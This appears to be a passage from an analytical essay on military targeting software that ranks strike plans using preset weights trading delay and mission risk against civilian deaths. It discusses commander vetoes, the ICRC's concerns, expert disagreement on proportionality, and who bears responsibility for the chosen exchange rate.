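An order in words also leaves more room for judgment than a numerical weight. An officer told to act quickly while sparing civilians has to decide what to do when the two conflict, and may decide badly. Software needs a number for how much delay to accept in order to reduce civilian harm. If the commander's order doesn't include that number, someone else has to supply it before the software can produce a plan.

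### The commander can reject the plan

Every tool in the published models lets a person intervene to some extent, at least before launch. If the commander can refuse plan A, the choice may seem to be the commander's alone.

The ICRC is concerned that this power can become a "rubber stamp". When one system combines several kinds of analysis into a single output, the person may only be able to approve or reject it. The risk of overreliance is greater when the output matches what the user expected. Dorsey adds that a commander may anchor on an early casualty estimate, and that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may lose the ability to make the judgment themselves. These risks are plausible, but her note doesn't measure how often they occur. At MIT, the participants who couldn't change the formula refused every forbidden strike.

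A veto protects against plans that are plainly unacceptable, but it gives less protection against an acceptable plan that is worse than another. Suppose the screen shows only plan A, which takes 12 minutes and has a 10 percent chance of failure and six expected deaths. A conscientious commander could approve it. Unless the screen also showed plan B, she wouldn't know that she could spare five people by waiting 24 minutes and accepting a slightly higher risk of failure.

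If she does see both plans and their results, the argument mostly fails, because she can compare five lives with 24 minutes and choose either plan, whatever the default weight was. The ranking may influence her, but she still makes the choice. So whether a preset weight takes a moral choice away from her depends heavily on what the software displays. A tool that returns one plan and a score leaves her much less to decide than one that returns several plans with their expected deaths, even if both use the same formula.

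Giving the commander several plans doesn't fully solve the problem if the software used the weights to choose those plans. Commanders in the mosaic warfare games could change their orders to get new options, but that helps only if they suspect a better plan exists.

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge the software's output, check it against another source and have enough time to think. Most of its criticism concerns machine learning, which makes software less predictable. A fixed weighted sum always gives the same score for the same inputs, and an expert can explain it in a few minutes, but a commander still can't challenge a weight she has never seen.

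The ICRC cites "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. A tool that penalises every minute gives a plan a lower score for waiting. The benefit of waiting counts towards the score only if the forecast shows fewer deaths, and forecasts may not include what a crew would learn by watching a building for another half hour.

### Numbers and intuition

Without weights in the software, the commander would still have to weigh deaths against time and risk. A commander who picks plan A by instinct also accepts five more deaths to save 24 minutes and reduce the risk of failure, but nobody else can look up how he weighed them. If the weight is a number in the software, other people can question it before anyone dies. Investigators can also rerun the software later with a different number, a test they can't run on a commander's instinct.

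DeWees and colleagues show how a commander could check her own numbers. In their example, she assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking two carriers and losing two jets then scores the same as sinking one carrier and losing no jets. If she strongly prefers one of these results, she should change the points.

Under the same points, sinking one carrier and losing two jets scores zero, the same as staying at home. Many commanders would gladly accept that exchange. But a commander who would, and who also considers the first two results equal, can't satisfy both judgments by changing the points, because treating those results as equal requires a carrier to be worth exactly two jets. Perhaps her judgments conflict, or perhaps the second carrier is worth less to her than the first and the straight-line scale is wrong. Either way,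 writing down the numbers has revealed a problem she might have missed by relying on instinct.

This benefit depends on someone being able to see the weights and their ranges. A visible exchange rate is easier to debate than a commander's intuition, but a hidden one may be harder to debate, because an officer can at least ask the commander for her reasons.

### Experts disagree

An experiment on proportionality provides the strongest evidence against relying on human judgment. *Unreliable protection* (2020), by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested whether experts give similar answers, respond to the factors that ought to matter and resist bias. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios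 and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

The experts disagreed, and the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Answers to two written scenarios may not match decisions in a real operation, where officers have legal advisers and much more information. But the result fits the tribunal committee's expectation that people with different backgrounds would assign different values.

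Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the problem as a missing coefficient. If $M$ is the value of a military target and $k$ the coefficient, the permitted number of civilian casualties would be

$$C_{\max} = kM$$

He said of the coefficient that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

An objective function can supply one anyway. Suppose a tool multiplies military value by $w_M$, subtracts civilian casualties $C$ multiplied by $w_C$, and gives not attacking a score of zero. It then favours the attack whenever

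$$w_M M - w_C C > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C < \frac{w_M}{w_C} M$$

The ratio of the weights is the coefficient. In Dillenburger's illustration, which counts objects instead of people, it is three.

This disagreement can support either side. If the outcome depends on which officer is on duty, civilians in one village may get much less protection than those in the next. A shared exchange rate would end that disparity. It could also save lives or time. Suppose a commander accepts a 20-minute delay to spare one person in the morning, then refuses a five-minute delay to spare one person in the afternoon. If a minute is worth the same in both missions, reversing the two decisions would have been better, because it would have spared the same number of people with 15 minutes less delay.

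A minute is often worth more in one mission than in another, as with the tank, and then it is right to treat the missions differently. Consistency is also a drawback when the shared number is wrong. Individual commanders err in different directions, some too cautious and others too ready to accept deaths, but a wrong preset weight skews every plan in the same direction. Over a thousand strikes, a small bias against civilians could do more harm than one commander's terrible decision.

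Judging strikes one by one might not reveal the bias in a preset weight. A trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law. The ICTY committee disagreed that a series of lawful attacks could add up to a crime, and read the suggestion as calling for an overall assessment of civilian victims against the campaign's goals. Checking a weight would require the same kind of overall assessment.

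The experiment also gives no grounds for calling a particular default the expert answer. An engineer who copies the American officers' average chooses more civilian deaths than one who copies the Israeli officers' average. *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 article on the philosophical implications, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would instead concentrate on the procedure before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Either approach would emphasize who chose a weight, and how carefully, more than finding the one correct number.

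### Who is responsible?

The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and their commanders, remain responsible for the legal decisions involved and can't transfer that responsibility to a computer program. DeWees and colleagues likewise place ethical responsibility on the decision-maker to whom a trade-off can be traced. Responsibility is harder to assign when the trade-off can't be traced to anyone with the authority to make it.

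| Who set the exchange rate | Whose choice it was |
|---|---|
| The commander, before the mission | The commander's, made early |
| A superior, in an order | The superior's, though the commander still has to refuse an unlawful attack |
| An engineer, who asked for approval and got no answer | Partly the engineer's, partly that of the officials who didn't answer |
| An engineer, who didn't know it was a value judgment | Nobody's with authority to make it |

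In the last case, the software shows only plan A, the commander approves it, and six people die, as forecast. Plan B would probably have spared five of them. The commander is responsible for approving an attack that she expected to kill six people. It's harder to blame her for preferring A to B if she had no reason to think that B existed. If she knew that the tool discarded plans but never asked how, she shares the blame for that too.

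The engineer may have been careless, but he didn't choose those deaths, because he set the weights years earlier without knowing about the launcher or the town. The officials who bought the software had more opportunity to notice the problem. They could have required the supplier to state how many minutes, aircraft or percentage points of success counted as much as one death, and then found someone with the authority to approve the answer.

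Perhaps none of them is criminally liable. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers people who launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The engineer didn't launch the attack, and the commander may have been right that six deaths weren't excessive. The ICRC acknowledges that decision-support software can make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible, but maintains that the parties to a conflict remain responsible for the effects of the systems they use.

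An investigator could at least find out whether the weight mattered. If plan A ranks first at every exchange rate that a reasonable commander might defend, the engineer's choice among those rates did not affect which plan came first. If plan B overtakes it at six minutes per death, and a reasonable commander might defend that rate, the weight determined which plan the commander saw, and the investigator would need to ask who approved that weight.
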